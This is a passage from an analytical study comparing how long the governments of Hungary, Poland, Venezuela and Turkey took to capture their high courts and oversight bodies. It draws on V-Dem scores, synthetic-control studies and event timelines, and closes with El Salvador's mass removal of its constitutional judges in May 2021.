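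The alliance collapsed in 2013. In December prosecutors began corruption cases against businesspeople and AKP politicians, and leaked material implicated Erdoğan and his family. He called the investigations a coup attempt by a "parallel state". His government removed or reassigned hundreds of judges and prosecutors, which ended the investigations.

The government then moved to take control of the council. A law of February 2014 let the justice minister assign members to the council's chambers, gave him more say over discipline, and dismissed the council's senior staff. The Constitutional Court annulled much of the law in April, but the ruling was not retroactive, so the staff did not get their posts back. In October the lower courts voted again for their ten seats, and a slate friendly to the government won most of them. The winners, the president's appointees, the minister and his deputy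 together gave the government a majority of the 22 seats. Erdoğan had needed 142 months to gain control of the council, the first judicial body that he, rather than an alliance, controlled.

The Constitutional Court still ruled against Erdoğan's government. In March 2014 the government blocked Twitter, where users were sharing recordings of officials that seemed to confirm the corruption, and within two weeks the Court found that the ban violated freedom of expression. In February 2016 it ruled that the authorities had violated the rights of Can Dündar and Erdem Gül, two journalists jailed for reporting that Turkey's intelligence service was sending arms to Syria. A lower court released them within hours. Erdoğan, by then president, said he did not respect the decision and would not obey it. Judges appointed by his predecessor as president, Abdullah Gül, voted for both rulings.

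### After the coup attempt

On 15 July 2016 part of the army tried to overthrow Erdoğan. He blamed the Gülen movement, which denies any part in it. By the next day the judicial council had suspended about 2,700 judges and prosecutors. Nobody could have investigated that many people overnight, so officials must have drawn up lists beforehand. The dismissals eventually removed more than a quarter of the country's judges and prosecutors. The government could move this fast because it already controlled the council. If the coup attempt had come in early 2014, many of the people on those lists would have had friends on the council.

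The Constitutional Court expelled two of its own members, both Gül appointees, on 4 August 2016. In October it declined to review emergency decrees, abandoning its practice since 1991 of checking whether such decrees really dealt with the emergency. The government was using them to dismiss officials and close newspapers and associations. October 2016 is the best date for effective control because the Court had withdrawn from the disputes in which the government most wanted to act unchecked.

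Six months later, still under the state of emergency, 51.4 per cent of voters approved the change to a presidential system. The president appoints four of the new judicial council's thirteen members, the justice minister and a deputy sit automatically, and parliament chooses the other seven, so judges no longer elect any. The Constitutional Court shrank to fifteen members, and the president appoints twelve of them. Most of the presidential system took effect after Erdoğan's re-election in 2018, and Freedom House judged in *Freedom in the World 2019* (2019) that the new system had eradicated key checks on the executive. For the courts, the referendum mostly made permanent what the dismissals had already achieved.

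### Did the damage start in 2010?

Nuno Garoupa and Rok Spruk, who also worked on the Venezuelan study, regard the first referendum as the turning point in *Populist Constitutional Backsliding and Judicial Independence* (2024). They again use synthetic control, comparing Turkey with a weighted mix of places that had no such referendum. They draw on fifteen Mediterranean and nearby cases: nine in southern Europe (Portugal, Spain, Italy, Malta, Slovenia, Albania, North Macedonia, Greece and Cyprus), three in north-west Africa (Morocco, Algeria and Mauritania), and Israel, Jordan and the West Bank. For high court independence, the mix that best matches Turkey before the referendum is 60 per cent Cyprus, 28 per cent Portugal and 12 per cent North Macedonia.

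Turkey's real and artificial scores stay very close until 2010. Afterwards the real score falls below the artificial one by about 1.2 points on high court independence and 2.6 points on the government's compliance with the high court, both on V-Dem's model scale. On the 0-to-1 judicial constraints index, the gap is 0.57. Leaving out Cyprus barely changes the results. When Garoupa and Spruk instead treat the AKP's 2002 election victory as the break, the scores do not diverge.

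The result for the high court is weaker than the others. Turkey's gap on this measure did not stand out from the gaps the same method produces for other countries until several years after the referendum. In one version of the test, a gap that large would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time. Garoupa and Spruk call the erosion of high court independence gradual, in contrast to the rapid rise in court-packing and purges.

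They also conclude that the 2017 referendum had no noticeable effect, but their test cannot settle this. It requires an artificial Turkey that matches the real one up to 2017, and they could not build one because the real Turkey had diverged from the comparison countries after 2011. Their main conclusion has the same difficulty, since their estimate of the 2010 referendum's effect includes the effects of everything that came after it, including the reassignments of 2014 and the dismissals of 2016. The evidence strongly suggests that the decline began around 2011. It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if Erdoğan and the Gülen movement had stayed allies or the coup attempt had never taken place.

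### The score date

The first two columns of scores below come from Garoupa and Spruk. They cite V-Dem's 2022 edition (version 12), but some of their charts run to 2023, which that edition does not cover, so the version is uncertain. The last column is V-Dem's rule of law index, which also covers matters such as corruption and the impartiality of officials. Its values come from *Turkey’s rule of law index plummets to historic lows*, published by Stockholm Center for Freedom, a rights group founded by exiled Turkish journalists.

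| Year | High court independence | Judicial constraints index | Rule of law index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.547 | 0.832 | |
| 2002 | | | 0.741 |
| 2005 | 1.709 | 0.863 | |
| 2009 | 1.835 | 0.858 | 0.651 |
| 2010 | | | 0.535 |
| 2015 | | | 0.375 |
| 2018 | | | 0.138 |

The experts saw no loss of judicial independence in the AKP's first seven years. The high court's score rose, which is unsurprising because the court had just tried to close the governing party. The rule of law index fell over the same years, presumably because of its other components.

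The score date for the judicial constraints index is probably 2011. V-Dem's *Judicial and legislative constraints on the executive in Turkey* (2017) says that the index had been falling since 2010, and Garoupa and Spruk's statistical tests place the break in 2011. The referendum came too late in 2010 to affect much of that year. The rule of law index gives a less precise date. It fell by 0.603 points between 2002 and 2018 and passed the midpoint of that fall, a score of about 0.44, between 2011 and 2015.

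High court independence gives a later date, if it gives one at all. The baseline year is 2001, when the score was probably close to its value for 2000. By 2009 it was nearly 0.3 points higher, so it had to fall that far just to return to the baseline. If the artificial Turkey stayed near its 2009 score of 1.73, a gap of 1.2 would put the real Turkey at about 0.5, roughly a point below the baseline. The intervals around the baseline and the later score would separate only if each extended less than about half a point towards the other. A score date in the mid-2010s is plausible, but if the intervals are wide, the Court may never pass the test.

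A score of 0.5 is still slightly above V-Dem's average for all countries and years. The experts evidently thought the court had lost much of its independence but had not become as obedient as Venezuela's.

### Did the judges bring it on themselves?

Esen (2025), in *Judicial transformation in a competitive authoritarian regime*, argues that the courts' own record helped the AKP capture them. When judges keep siding with an old elite against an elected government, the government can present an attack on them as an advance for democracy. In Turkey, the Court had accepted the opposition's case against Gül's election, which relied on a reading of the rules that Somer calls dubious. The judges had then come within one vote of dissolving the AKP, which almost half the voters had just supported. Some liberals who distrusted Erdoğan still backed the 2010 package, under the slogan "not enough, but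 yes".

Public support mattered more in Turkey than in Hungary, where Orbán's two-thirds majority could change the constitution on its own. The AKP had to win a referendum, and a court with a reputation for fairness would have been harder to campaign against. Esen's argument is convincing to that extent.

The judges' bias explains the referendum better than it explains the capture. Hungary's government neutralized its constitutional court in 34 months and Poland's did so in 13, though neither court had ever tried to dissolve a governing party. The hostility of Turkey's judges also delayed their capture. Somer reports that in the AKP's first years most of the resistance came from the high judiciary, along with parliament, the media and President Sezer. Once Gül was president, he could have replaced the judges one by one as they retired, even if voters had rejected the package. The judges probably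 had fewer defenders in 2010 because of their bias, but fairer judges would still have been an obstacle to Erdoğan.

### A court that others ignore

The Constitutional Court still rules against the state in 2026, but other courts increasingly refuse to carry out its decisions. This began in January 2018, when criminal courts in Istanbul refused to release the journalists Mehmet Altan and Şahin Alpay after the Court had ruled for them. In 2023 the Supreme Court of Appeals refused to free Can Atalay, whom voters had elected to parliament while he was in prison, and called for criminal proceedings against the Constitutional Court judges who had ruled for him.

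The refusal has since become a precedent. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, cited the Atalay case when it overturned the reinstatement of an academic who had lost his job for signing a petition in 2016. The Constitutional Court had ruled in 2019 that the petition was protected speech. But according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s judicial crisis deepens as Council of State defies Constitutional Court*, the Council of State held that lower administrative courts need not follow the Constitutional Court's findings of rights violations.

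The case of Tayfun Kahraman, a city planner, shows how little the Court can do about this. He is serving 18 years over the Gezi Park protests of 2013. In July 2025 the Court ordered a retrial, but an Istanbul criminal court refused, saying the Court had exceeded its powers. The Court ruled for him again in April 2026. In its reasons, published on 6 October, it warned that such refusals would "inevitably plunge the legal system into chaos" (Stockholm Center for Freedom, *Turkey’s top court warns of ‘chaos’ over refusal to retry Gezi defendant*). The Court did not order his release. A deputy chairman of the Nationalist Movement Party, Erdoğan's ally in parliament, said the retrial must go ahead, so the governing camp does not seem united behind the Istanbul judges.

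Rulings the state dislikes can also come very late. In December 2025 the Constitutional Court ruled that long-standing bans on books and magazines violated press freedom. The oldest application dated from 2016, and according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s top court says publication seizures became permanent bans, violated free speech* (2026), the judgment appeared in the Official Gazette only in September 2026. The European Court of Human Rights has criticised the Constitutional Court for taking nearly four years over an appeal by the jailed Kurdish politician Selahattin Demirtaş.

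Hungary's government captured the constitutional court and left many ordinary judges alone. Turkey's government has a firmer hold on the ordinary courts than on the Constitutional Court, through the council that decides judges' careers. The president and parliament choose eleven of the council's thirteen members. When the Constitutional Court issues an unwelcome ruling, the government can often leave it to a criminal court in Istanbul to defy it. V-Dem's question about compliance concerns the government's own conduct, so it may not fully capture this defiance. The Constitutional Court sent a copy of the Kahraman judgment to the judicial council, which could discipline the judges who refused to follow the first judgment.

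## Did oversight bodies fall sooner than courts?

In each of the four countries, the government controlled at least one oversight body before it had effective control of the high court. Hungary's government gained control of the audit office after one month and the Constitutional Court after 34. But some central bankers and auditors held out longer than the judges, and Poland's ombudsman never came under government control.

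| Country | Body | Event | Date | Full months in office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Audit office | New president takes over | July 2010 | 1 |
| | Election commission | Parliament replaces the members early | Summer 2010 | About 2 |
| | Media Council | Governing parties choose every member | October 2010 | 4 |
| | Chief prosecutor | Parliament elects Péter Polt | December 2010 | 6 |
| | Fiscal Council | A new council replaces the old one | January 2011 | 7 |
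| | Central bank | Majority on the rate-setting council | March 2011 | 9 |
| | | New governor | March 2013 | 33 |
| | *Constitutional Court* | | April 2013 | 34 |
| Poland | Public television | Minister appoints a new head | January 2016 | 1 |
| | Prosecutor general | Merger with the justice ministry | March 2016 | 3 |
| | *Constitutional Tribunal* | | December 2016 | 13 |
| | Audit office | Marian Banaś elected, but soon breaks with PiS | August 2019 | 45 |
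| | Ombudsman | | Never | |
| Venezuela | Prosecutor, ombudsman and comptroller | Parliament makes lasting appointments | December 2000 | 22 |
| | Election council | Supreme Tribunal names the members | August 2003 | 54 |
| | *Supreme Tribunal* | | December 2004 | 70 |
| Turkey | Broadcasting regulator | Majority on the board | July 2005 | 31 |
| | Economic regulators | Decree puts them under ministers' supervision | August 2011 | 104 |
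| | Prosecutors | Majority on the judicial council | October 2014 | 142 |
| | *Constitutional Court* | | October 2016 | 166 |
| | Central bank | First dismissal of a governor | July 2019 | 199 |

### Hungary

Hungary's parliament elects the head of the State Audit Office for 12 years. The election requires a two-thirds majority, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian parliament elects State Audit Office head*. Fidesz had that majority and did not have to remove anybody, because the post had been empty since 9 December 2009. The previous parliament had not filled it. The official running the office in the meantime could not approve an annual audit plan, according to the State Audit Office of Hungary (2011). László Domokos, until then a Fidesz member of parliament, took over on 5 July 2010.

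Domokos stayed for the full 12 years, and parliament then gave the next 12-year term to another candidate recommended by the governing parties (Hungarian Politics, *New president elected to State Audit Office for 12 year term*, 2022). The office eventually targeted the opposition. According to SGI, it fined two opposition parties 16 million forints each for renting offices below market rates but did not scrutinize Fidesz in the same way.

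Fidesz chose all the members of the Media Council in October 2010 for nine-year terms. An amendment in July 2011 let them stay on if parliament could not find a two-thirds majority for their successors. Call shows that the Council used its powers much more heavily in 2014, after Orbán fell out with Lajos Simicska, a media owner and former ally. It gave 31 radio frequencies to a station owned by another ally and approved a media merger that had been pending since 2010. The government had therefore controlled the Council for more than three years before making full use of its powers.

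Parliament also cut short the election commissioners' terms in the summer of 2010, before that October's local elections. Call puts more weight on a 2013 law requiring a two-thirds vote to elect the commission. That law made it harder for a later government to replace the members, but Fidesz had already chosen the commission.

In December 2010 parliament elected Péter Polt as chief prosecutor for nine years. He had belonged to Fidesz from 1993 to 1995 and had held the job once before. By the time he became president of the Constitutional Court in June 2025, he had led the prosecution service for 21 of its 35 years, according to Portfolio's *Hungarian MPs elect new Constitutional Court President, Prosecutor General* (2025).

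A 2008 statute had created the Fiscal Council to check the government's budget forecasts. After the council criticised the new government's budget plans, parliament cut its funding and replaced it from January 2011 with a three-member council made up of the head of the audit office, the central bank governor and a chair named by Hungary's president. Domokos already ran the audit office, and the new chair, Zsigmond Járai, had been finance minister in Orbán's first government, so the government's side had two of the three seats.

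András Simor, the central bank governor, refused to resign, and his term ran until March 2013. The government bypassed him through parliament, which in March 2011 chose four of the seven people who set interest rates. Those four did not vote as a bloc at first, but in August 2012 they outvoted Simor and his two deputies and began cutting rates. Economy minister György Matolcsy succeeded Simor in March 2013.

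Two weeks later, in *Hungary is on the Verge of Tyranny*, Scheppele (2013) told a US government commission that Fidesz now held all the powers of government without checks. She was right about the oversight bodies but about two weeks early on the Constitutional Court, whose majority changed on 3 April.

### Poland

PiS began with public broadcasting, which strongly influences how much voters hear about a government's failings, although it is not an oversight body. At the end of December 2015 parliament passed a short law that ended the managers' terms and let the treasury minister appoint new ones. On 8 January the minister put Jacek Kurski, a former PiS politician, in charge of public television. The law took these appointments away from the National Broadcasting Council, a regulator established by the constitution. The Constitutional Tribunal objected to this change in December 2016, but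 by then PiS and its allies had chosen all the council's members, because the previous members' terms had ended that summer.

In *Choice Illusions*, Szwed (2025) argues that scholars have judged Poland's public media too leniently, partly because private broadcasters still offered an alternative. He argues that Fidesz and PiS used captured institutions to make losing elections less likely. That goal gives a government a reason to capture broadcasters and election bodies early, even if neither can overturn a law.

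Poland's prosecutor general had been independent of the government since 2010. A law that took effect on 4 March 2016 gave the post to the justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro. The outgoing prosecutor general, Andrzej Seremet, had less than a month of his six-year term left. The merger gave Ziobro control of criminal investigations and the power he used in 2017 to challenge the judicial council law before the Constitutional Tribunal.

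PiS had less success with the ombudsman. Adam Bodnar had started a five-year term two months before the party took office and repeatedly challenged its laws in court. Parliament cut his budget but could not easily dismiss him. When his term ended in September 2020, the law kept him in office until both chambers agreed on a successor, and the opposition now controlled the Senate. The captured Tribunal ruled in April 2021 that he could not stay on indefinitely. He left in July, but PiS still needed the Senate's consent to replace him, and the two chambers settled on Marcin Wiącek, an independent lawyer whom the opposition supported.

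The audit office also had a head with a fixed term, so PiS waited 45 months, until August 2019, to install its own finance minister, Marian Banaś. Within weeks, journalists reported that people connected to organised crime were using a building he owned. Party leaders wanted him to resign, but he refused, and the law gave them no easy way to remove him. Within a few months of his appointment, PiS had lost his loyalty. In May 2021 his office reported that the prime minister had lacked a legal basis for ordering preparations for a postal election the year before.

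Poland is a mixed case. PiS took control of the prosecution service ten months before it took control of the Constitutional Tribunal, but the audit office and the ombudsman were still independent at that point.

### Venezuela

Judged by appointments alone, Chávez's allies took control of the high court and three oversight offices in the same month. In December 1999, the Constituent Assembly named a chief prosecutor, an ombudsman and a comptroller, whose job was to audit public spending. The Israel Democracy Institute's *The Takeover of Law Enforcement and Security Agencies* says that Chávez's allies also replaced most senior prosecutors and the Supreme Court justices that year.

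Two of the three soon caused trouble for the government. The prosecutor, Javier Elechiguerra, investigated Chávez's ally Luis Miquilena. The ombudsman, Dilia Parra, asked the Supreme Tribunal to block a law that let parliament bypass the constitution's procedure for nominating candidates to these posts. In December 2000 parliament used that law to replace both of them, but kept the comptroller, Clodosbaldo Russián. Chávez's vice-president, Isaías Rodríguez, became prosecutor, and Germán Mundaraín became ombudsman. December 2000 is therefore the better date for when the government gained control of these offices, four years before it had effective control of the full Tribunal.

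The election council took longer to neutralize. In late 2002 its members agreed to hold a non-binding vote on whether Chávez should resign, but the Tribunal stopped the vote. Parliament could not reach the two-thirds majority needed to choose a new council, so in August 2003 the Tribunal's Constitutional Chamber named the five members itself. Three of them usually sided with the government. This council later handled the petition to recall Chávez.

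The order was therefore more complicated than the table shows. The government gained control of the prosecutor and the ombudsman well before it could rely on the full Tribunal, but friendly judges in one chamber helped it take over the election council.

### Turkey

The AKP easily took control of Turkey's broadcasting regulator. A constitutional amendment in 2005 let parties nominate its nine members in proportion to their seats in parliament, so the AKP won a majority that July. The party did not gain comparable control over the Constitutional Court for another eleven years.

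Turkey created or strengthened several independent economic regulators around the time of its 2001 financial crisis, including those for banking and energy. The AKP had been filling their boards for years when the cabinet issued Decree 649 in August 2011. The decree left the boards in place but let ministers inspect all of the regulators' activities and decisions, so any official who displeased a minister could expect an inspection. The cabinet didn't need a debate in parliament because parliament had temporarily given it the power to legislate by decree.

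Erdoğan could not rely on prosecutors until he won control of the judicial council in October 2014. While the Gülen movement was still his ally, it dominated both the prosecution and the police, according to the Israel Democracy Institute.

Turkey's election board could not fall sooner than the courts, because all its members are judges from two high courts. In July 2016 parliament ended the terms of nearly everyone on those courts, and the judicial council chose most of their replacements. During the count in the April 2017 referendum, the board accepted ballots that lacked an official stamp. Opposition parties said this broke the election law.

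The central bank was the last to come under government control. In 2006 President Sezer rejected the AKP's first choice for governor, and the party had to find another. By 2011 it had its own candidate, Erdem Başçı, in the post. But in January 2014 he more than doubled the bank's main interest rate to 10 per cent, despite Erdoğan's public opposition to any increase. As at Turkey's Constitutional Court, making the appointment did not guarantee control.

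Decrees in July 2018 removed the legal protection of the Turkish central bank governor's five-year term. A year later Erdoğan dismissed the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, complaining that he had not followed instructions to cut interest rates. He dismissed the next governor in November 2020 and another in March 2021, two days after a rate rise. According to *Institutional backsliding under liberal democratic backsliding*, personal loyalty to the leader replaced professional rules after prolonged pressure.

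### What made a body quick to take

An audit office or a prosecution service usually has a single head, so one appointment can change its direction, even sooner if the post is vacant. Orbán needed eight friendly judges for a majority on the Constitutional Court but only one friendly auditor to lead the audit office.

How the head is appointed matters just as much. If a minister or a simple majority in parliament makes the choice, whoever wins the election gets that power at once. Hungary required a two-thirds vote for the head of its audit office, which would normally force a compromise, but the ruling party held two-thirds of the seats. Poland's ombudsman survived because his successor needed the approval of the Senate, which PiS no longer controlled.

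Many of these bodies also depend on ordinary statutes. Hungary's parliament could abolish the Fiscal Council, and Poland's could move the prosecutor general into a ministry, without amending the constitution. But the next government can use the same method. After PiS lost power in December 2023, the new government replaced the heads of public television within a week. Its justice minister, the former ombudsman Adam Bodnar, automatically became prosecutor general.

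Call offers another explanation for the order in which institutions fall, arguing that leaders concentrate on those that can block them and seem willing to do so. Call ranks Hungary's Constitutional Court as a high threat in 2010 and the media and the electoral system as medium threats. This fits Orbán's repeated attacks on the Court until 2013, but it does not explain why the media regulator and the election commission fell years earlier. Threat seems to explain how hard a government tries to neutralize an institution, but the appointment rules explain more of how soon it succeeds.

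### Terms, markets and disloyal appointees

Fixed terms caused several of the longest delays. Simor left Hungary's central bank on the day his term ended, and PiS got its first auditor only when the previous one's term was nearly over. But once a government has filled a post, a long term protects its own appointee. Bánkuti and Scheppele pointed out in *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* that Fidesz had placed loyalists in long-term posts from which they could obstruct future governments.

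That became a practical problem when Fidesz lost the April 2026 election. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, asked eight senior officials, including the chief prosecutor and the heads of the audit office and the Media Council, to resign by 31 May. None had done so by mid-June, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *The removal of high public office holders* (2026). The committee, a human rights group, thinks exceptional removals could be justified but warns against abolishing or reorganising an institution just to remove its head. Magyar had a two-thirds majority of his own, and in July his side removed Hungary's president. In August parliament elected András Baka, the Supreme Court president whom Fidesz had ousted, to the post, according to RTHK's *Orban critic elected president of Hungary* (2026).

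Markets give central banks a protection that auditors lack. If investors expect a government to force interest rates down, they may sell its currency and bonds within hours. In December 2011 Hungary's parliament passed a law that weakened Simor's position. The European Union and the International Monetary Fund broke off preliminary loan talks, the forint fell to a record low in January, and the government later amended the law. In Turkey, the lira lost up to 15 per cent when markets opened after Erdoğan dismissed the central bank's governor in March 2021. The market reaction made capturing the bank more damaging but did not prevent it. After the 2023 election Erdoğan let a new governor raise rates sharply, but he kept the power to dismiss her.

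The third obstacle was disloyalty. A body with a single head is quick to capture, but the government then depends on one person. Banaś turned against PiS, and Luisa Ortega Díaz, Venezuela's chief prosecutor since December 2007, turned against Maduro in 2017. She publicly condemned the Tribunal's attempt to take over parliament's powers, and that August a new, government-controlled Constituent Assembly dismissed her. Maduro could remove his prosecutor within months, whereas PiS could not remove its auditor at all, mainly because Maduro had an assembly that recognised no legal limits.

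### The order in V-Dem's scores

In *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (2022), V-Dem researchers Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues tested whether oversight usually declines before other parts of democracy. They used version 12 of the V-Dem dataset to study 69 completed declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021. Democracy broke down in 62 of them. The researchers compared 31 indicators in pairs and inferred that one had fallen before the other if it scored lower in more than half of the observed stages of decline.

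Checks by state institutions, including courts, tended to fall first, followed by the media and civil society, and then elections. Executive oversight and the autonomy of election authorities fell earlier in the countries where democracy broke down than in the seven where it survived. With only seven surviving democracies for comparison, this is weak evidence that losing these checks causes a breakdown.

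Another weakness of the method is that it infers timing from the level of the scores, so a body that was already weak can look as if it fell early. If a country's prosecutors were less independent than its judges before the decline began, the method could rank their fall first even if both lost independence in the same year. It also does not measure how much time passed between changes. The months in the table above are better evidence for these four countries, though they cannot show whether the same order holds elsewhere.

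Sato and colleagues also found that high court independence fell earlier in the sequence after 1994 than in previous periods. The gap between the decline of oversight bodies and that of courts may therefore be smaller under recent autocrats than under earlier ones.

Sato and colleagues don't report yearly scores for the four countries, but the events suggest when the scores should have fallen. If the experts noticed each takeover promptly, the executive oversight score should have fallen by 2011 in Hungary, in 2016 in Poland and by 2001 in Venezuela. Poland's score should have fallen less than the merger alone would suggest, because it also covers the ombudsman, who kept his independence. Turkey's score should have fallen clearly by 2015, the first full year after Erdoğan gained control of the judicial council.

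Scores for election authorities should drop most clearly in 2010 or 2011 in Hungary, in 2004 in Venezuela and around 2017 in Turkey. Call confirms that V-Dem's score for Hungary's election commission declined, but does not say in which year it fell most. Freedom House's rating of Hungary's elections, which Call also cites, did not change between 2006 and 2014, even though control of the commission changed in 2010. That rating covers the whole electoral process.

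## What set the pace, and how fast can it go?

Effective control of the high court took 13 months in Poland, 34 in Hungary, 70 in Venezuela and 166 in Turkey. The table also shows when judges chosen by the governing side alone became a majority, and the likely score date for V-Dem's judicial constraints index.

| Country | Government's judges become a majority | Effective control | Likely score date |
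|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 15 months (February 2017) | 13 months (December 2016) | 2016 or 2017 |
| Hungary | 34 months (April 2013) | 34 months (April 2013) | 2010 to 2012 |
| Venezuela | 10 months (December 1999) | 70 months (December 2004) | 1999 or 2000 |
| Turkey | About 120 months (2012) | 166 months (October 2016) | 2011 |

The score dates are estimates, because the published studies of these countries do not include V-Dem's yearly intervals. In Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, the score dates come before effective control, by about five years in Turkey, because the index covers more than the highest court. Effective control is the better measure of how long a high court could still stop a government.

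### Where the time went

Four countries are too few for a statistical test to identify which of at least five possible explanations mattered most. But the records show what each government was waiting for.

Having a supermajority, or a constituent assembly with similar powers, poorly explains which governments moved fastest. Orbán had two-thirds of parliament from the start, yet PiS captured its court in less than half the time with a bare majority. PiS also had more reason to hurry, since it could not overrule the judges by amending the constitution. Orbán could have used his supermajority to add seats and win a court majority at 15 months, but he took longer.

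The power to change the constitution probably affected the depth of the damage more than its speed. *Why Does Backsliding Depth Vary?* (Benaidja and Bakchiche, 2026) describes a "constitutional threshold", the point at which a government has enough formal authority to rewrite the rules of political competition and protect itself from defeat. It argues that Hungary crossed this threshold between 2011 and 2013 and that Poland never did, because PiS could not amend the constitution and the president could veto its laws. This is a reasonable explanation of why PiS lost power sooner, but it explains little about how quickly courts were captured, since PiS took control of its constitutional court faster than Hungary's government did.

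Vacancies and fixed terms explain more of the difference. In Poland, five seats on the Constitutional Tribunal opened within weeks of the 2015 election, and its presidency opened a year later. In Hungary, Orbán could not appoint his eighth judge until others left in early 2013. In Turkey, the AKP could not appoint any constitutional judges until President Sezer's term ended in 2007. But fixed terms slow a government only if it lets judges finish them, and Chávez's Constituent Assembly replaced the whole court instead.

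Outside courts did not delay any of the four captures. The EU Court of Justice intervened to protect Poland's Supreme Court only after PiS had taken the Constitutional Tribunal. The European Union escalated slowly, as Benaidja and Bakchiche describe. Until 2017 it mostly issued criticism and commissioned expert opinions. It then turned to Article 7, which can lead to a member state losing its voting rights, but Hungary and Poland protected each other from it. Serious financial pressure came later still. In September 2022, more than nine years after the majority on Hungary's Constitutional Court changed, the European Commission proposed suspending about €7.5 billion in funds for the country. It also withheld about €35.4 billion from Poland until the government restored judicial independence, and the blocked money became an issue in the 2023 election. European pressure may have helped end PiS's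 rule, but it came too late to prevent the Tribunal's capture.

Divisions among allies account for most of the delay in Venezuela and much of the delay in Turkey, the two countries where the government gained effective control years after its judges became a majority. Chávez lost the support of some justices when Luis Miquilena broke with him. Erdoğan could not rely on judges close to the Gülen movement, or even on President Gül's appointees. Fidesz and PiS were more united and could choose judges without a partner whose interests might later diverge.

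Emergencies can greatly shorten the last step, but this seems to depend on the capture already being well advanced. The coup attempt of 2016 had this effect in Turkey, but Venezuela's coup of April 2002 did not. The most likely reason is that Erdoğan already controlled the judicial council, while Chávez still faced a divided Tribunal and did not have the means to purge it.

### Formal and informal measures

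Speed may also depend on whether a government changes the rules or breaks them. Aydin Cakir distinguishes formal court-curbing, which restructures the judiciary through constitutional and legal reform, from informal court-curbing, which uses unconstitutional methods such as removing judges unilaterally or threatening to. Hungary relied mostly on formal measures and Poland mostly on informal ones.

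Aydin Cakir compared Poland and Hungary using synthetic control, the method used in the Venezuelan and Turkish studies. Judicial independence fell further in Poland than in Hungary. Public confidence in the courts fell by almost 15 per cent in Poland but did not decline significantly in Hungary.

She thinks the second result helps explain the first. When a government openly breaks the rules, the public becomes discontented and the courts lose standing, which weakens judges. Formal reforms look legitimate, at least until they take effect, so judges still feel they have public support and keep ruling against the government. The Hungarian Constitutional Court's resistance in 2012 fits this explanation.

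Simpler explanations exist, though. In 2012 most of the Hungarian judges were still those chosen under the old cross-party rule, and they might have resisted regardless of the polls. In Poland the government also ran a billboard campaign against judges, which could have damaged trust even if every reform had been lawful. The contrast between the two countries is also blurred because PiS used formal methods too, passing six laws on the Tribunal in about a year. The comparison shows that Poland's courts lost more independence, but it doesn't show how much sooner they lost it or that informal methods were the cause.

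*Stronger Than They Seem* (Sheets, 2021), an Oxford thesis, collected 10,303 decisions of Hungary's Constitutional Court from 1990 to 2020 and 1,151 of Poland's Tribunal from 2002 to 2020. Sheets assumed that a government wants its own laws upheld and its opponents' laws struck down, and kept only the cases in which she could infer the government's wishes this way. That left 4,947 Hungarian cases and 1,014 Polish ones.

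In Hungary, the Court was about 15 percentage points less likely to rule against the government after the new constitution took effect in January 2012, allowing for factors such as political competition and the type of complaint. For laws that the sitting government had passed itself, the drop was 17.5 points. Sheets also estimated the date of the largest break from the data. It was 27 May 2014 when she used individual cases, almost fourteen months after the government's judges became a majority, and 2013 when she used yearly figures. Some lag is natural, since her sample gives a routine complaint the same weight as a challenge to a major law.

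Her most useful test compares judges who heard the same cases between 2010 and 2016, so differences between cases cannot explain the results. The judges whom Fidesz had chosen alone were significantly less likely to vote against the government than those chosen under the cross-party rule. When Fidesz first governed, from 1998 to 2002, the judges it had nominated under the cross-party rule did not favour it, apparently because the need for the opposition's consent had kept strong partisans off the bench. This supports dating a court's capture by who appointed its majority, at least in Hungary. But once Sheets accounted for which party had nominated each judge, the effect of the appointment procedure was no longer statistically significant, so her figures cannot fully separate the effect of the rule from that of the party that used it.

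The Polish results are much weaker. The largest break fell on 27 October 2015, two days after the election and before PiS had taken office or changed any law. The way Sheets coded the cases may well have produced it. A ruling that struck down a Civic Platform law counted as a defeat for the government while Civic Platform governed, but as a victory once PiS took over. The Tribunal found fault with most of the laws in her sample, so the change of government could have turned many defeats into victories without any judge behaving differently.

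Looking only at laws passed by the sitting government avoids this problem. For those laws, the estimated fall after December 2015 was 26 points, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no change. A count of rulings would also miss much of what happened in 2016, when the Tribunal decided far fewer cases and the government refused to publish some of its judgments.

Sheets did find that Polish rulings varied with the overall strength of judges' legal protections. Changes that exposed judges to punishment seemed to matter at least as much as changes to the Tribunal's structure. In Hungary the structural changes mattered most, and she found no sign that the government had got its way by intimidating judges. Because it could appoint its own judges, it had little need to intimidate the sitting ones.

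### El Salvador, 1 May 2021

A government can move faster than any of these four did. Nayib Bukele became president of El Salvador on 1 June 2019 without a majority in the Legislative Assembly. During the pandemic the Constitutional Chamber, the five Supreme Court judges who decide constitutional questions, annulled several of his emergency measures. He disobeyed several of its rulings but lacked the votes to replace the judges.

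Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, won 56 of the 84 seats in the February 2021 election, according to Webber (2021), a Financial Times journalist. That gave it exactly two-thirds of the assembly, and smaller parties added to that majority. The new assembly first met on 1 May, 23 months into Bukele's presidency.

In *Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General*, Alvarado, Arauz and Lazo reconstructed that evening for the newspaper El Faro. The party kept its plans secret even from most of its own members, some of whom did not know the agenda the day before. The assembly dismissed all five judges with 64 votes. A party leader then read out five replacements, the assembly took a five-minute break, and the same 64 members approved them one by one. They also dismissed the attorney general, Raúl Melara, who had been investigating the government's pandemic spending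 and its secret talks with a criminal gang.

The dismissed judges ruled within about half an hour that their removal was unconstitutional, but the police settled the matter. At 9:35 p.m. an officer ordered the guards at the Supreme Court to keep the dismissed judges out, and the guard who received the order said he could not enforce it. Shortly before 11 p.m., the new judges entered their offices under police escort. At 12:30 a.m. the police took control of the attorney general's office for his successor, so the high court and the attorney general's office had both changed hands in one night.

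According to Hernández (2021), in *The Mass Removal of Constitutional Judges in El Salvador*, the constitution allows two-thirds of the assembly to remove these judges, but only for causes set out in law, and no law listed any. The assembly objected to the content of their rulings, which is not misconduct, and gave them no hearing. It also ignored the rule that replacements must come from a list drawn up by the judicial council.

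The United States government objected that night, and on 5 May the UN's expert on judicial independence said the assembly had not followed minimum guarantees of due process, according to the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2021). Bukele told foreign critics that he was cleaning house and that it was none of their business. Four months later the new judges ruled that he could run for immediate re-election, which lawyers had long understood the constitution to forbid.

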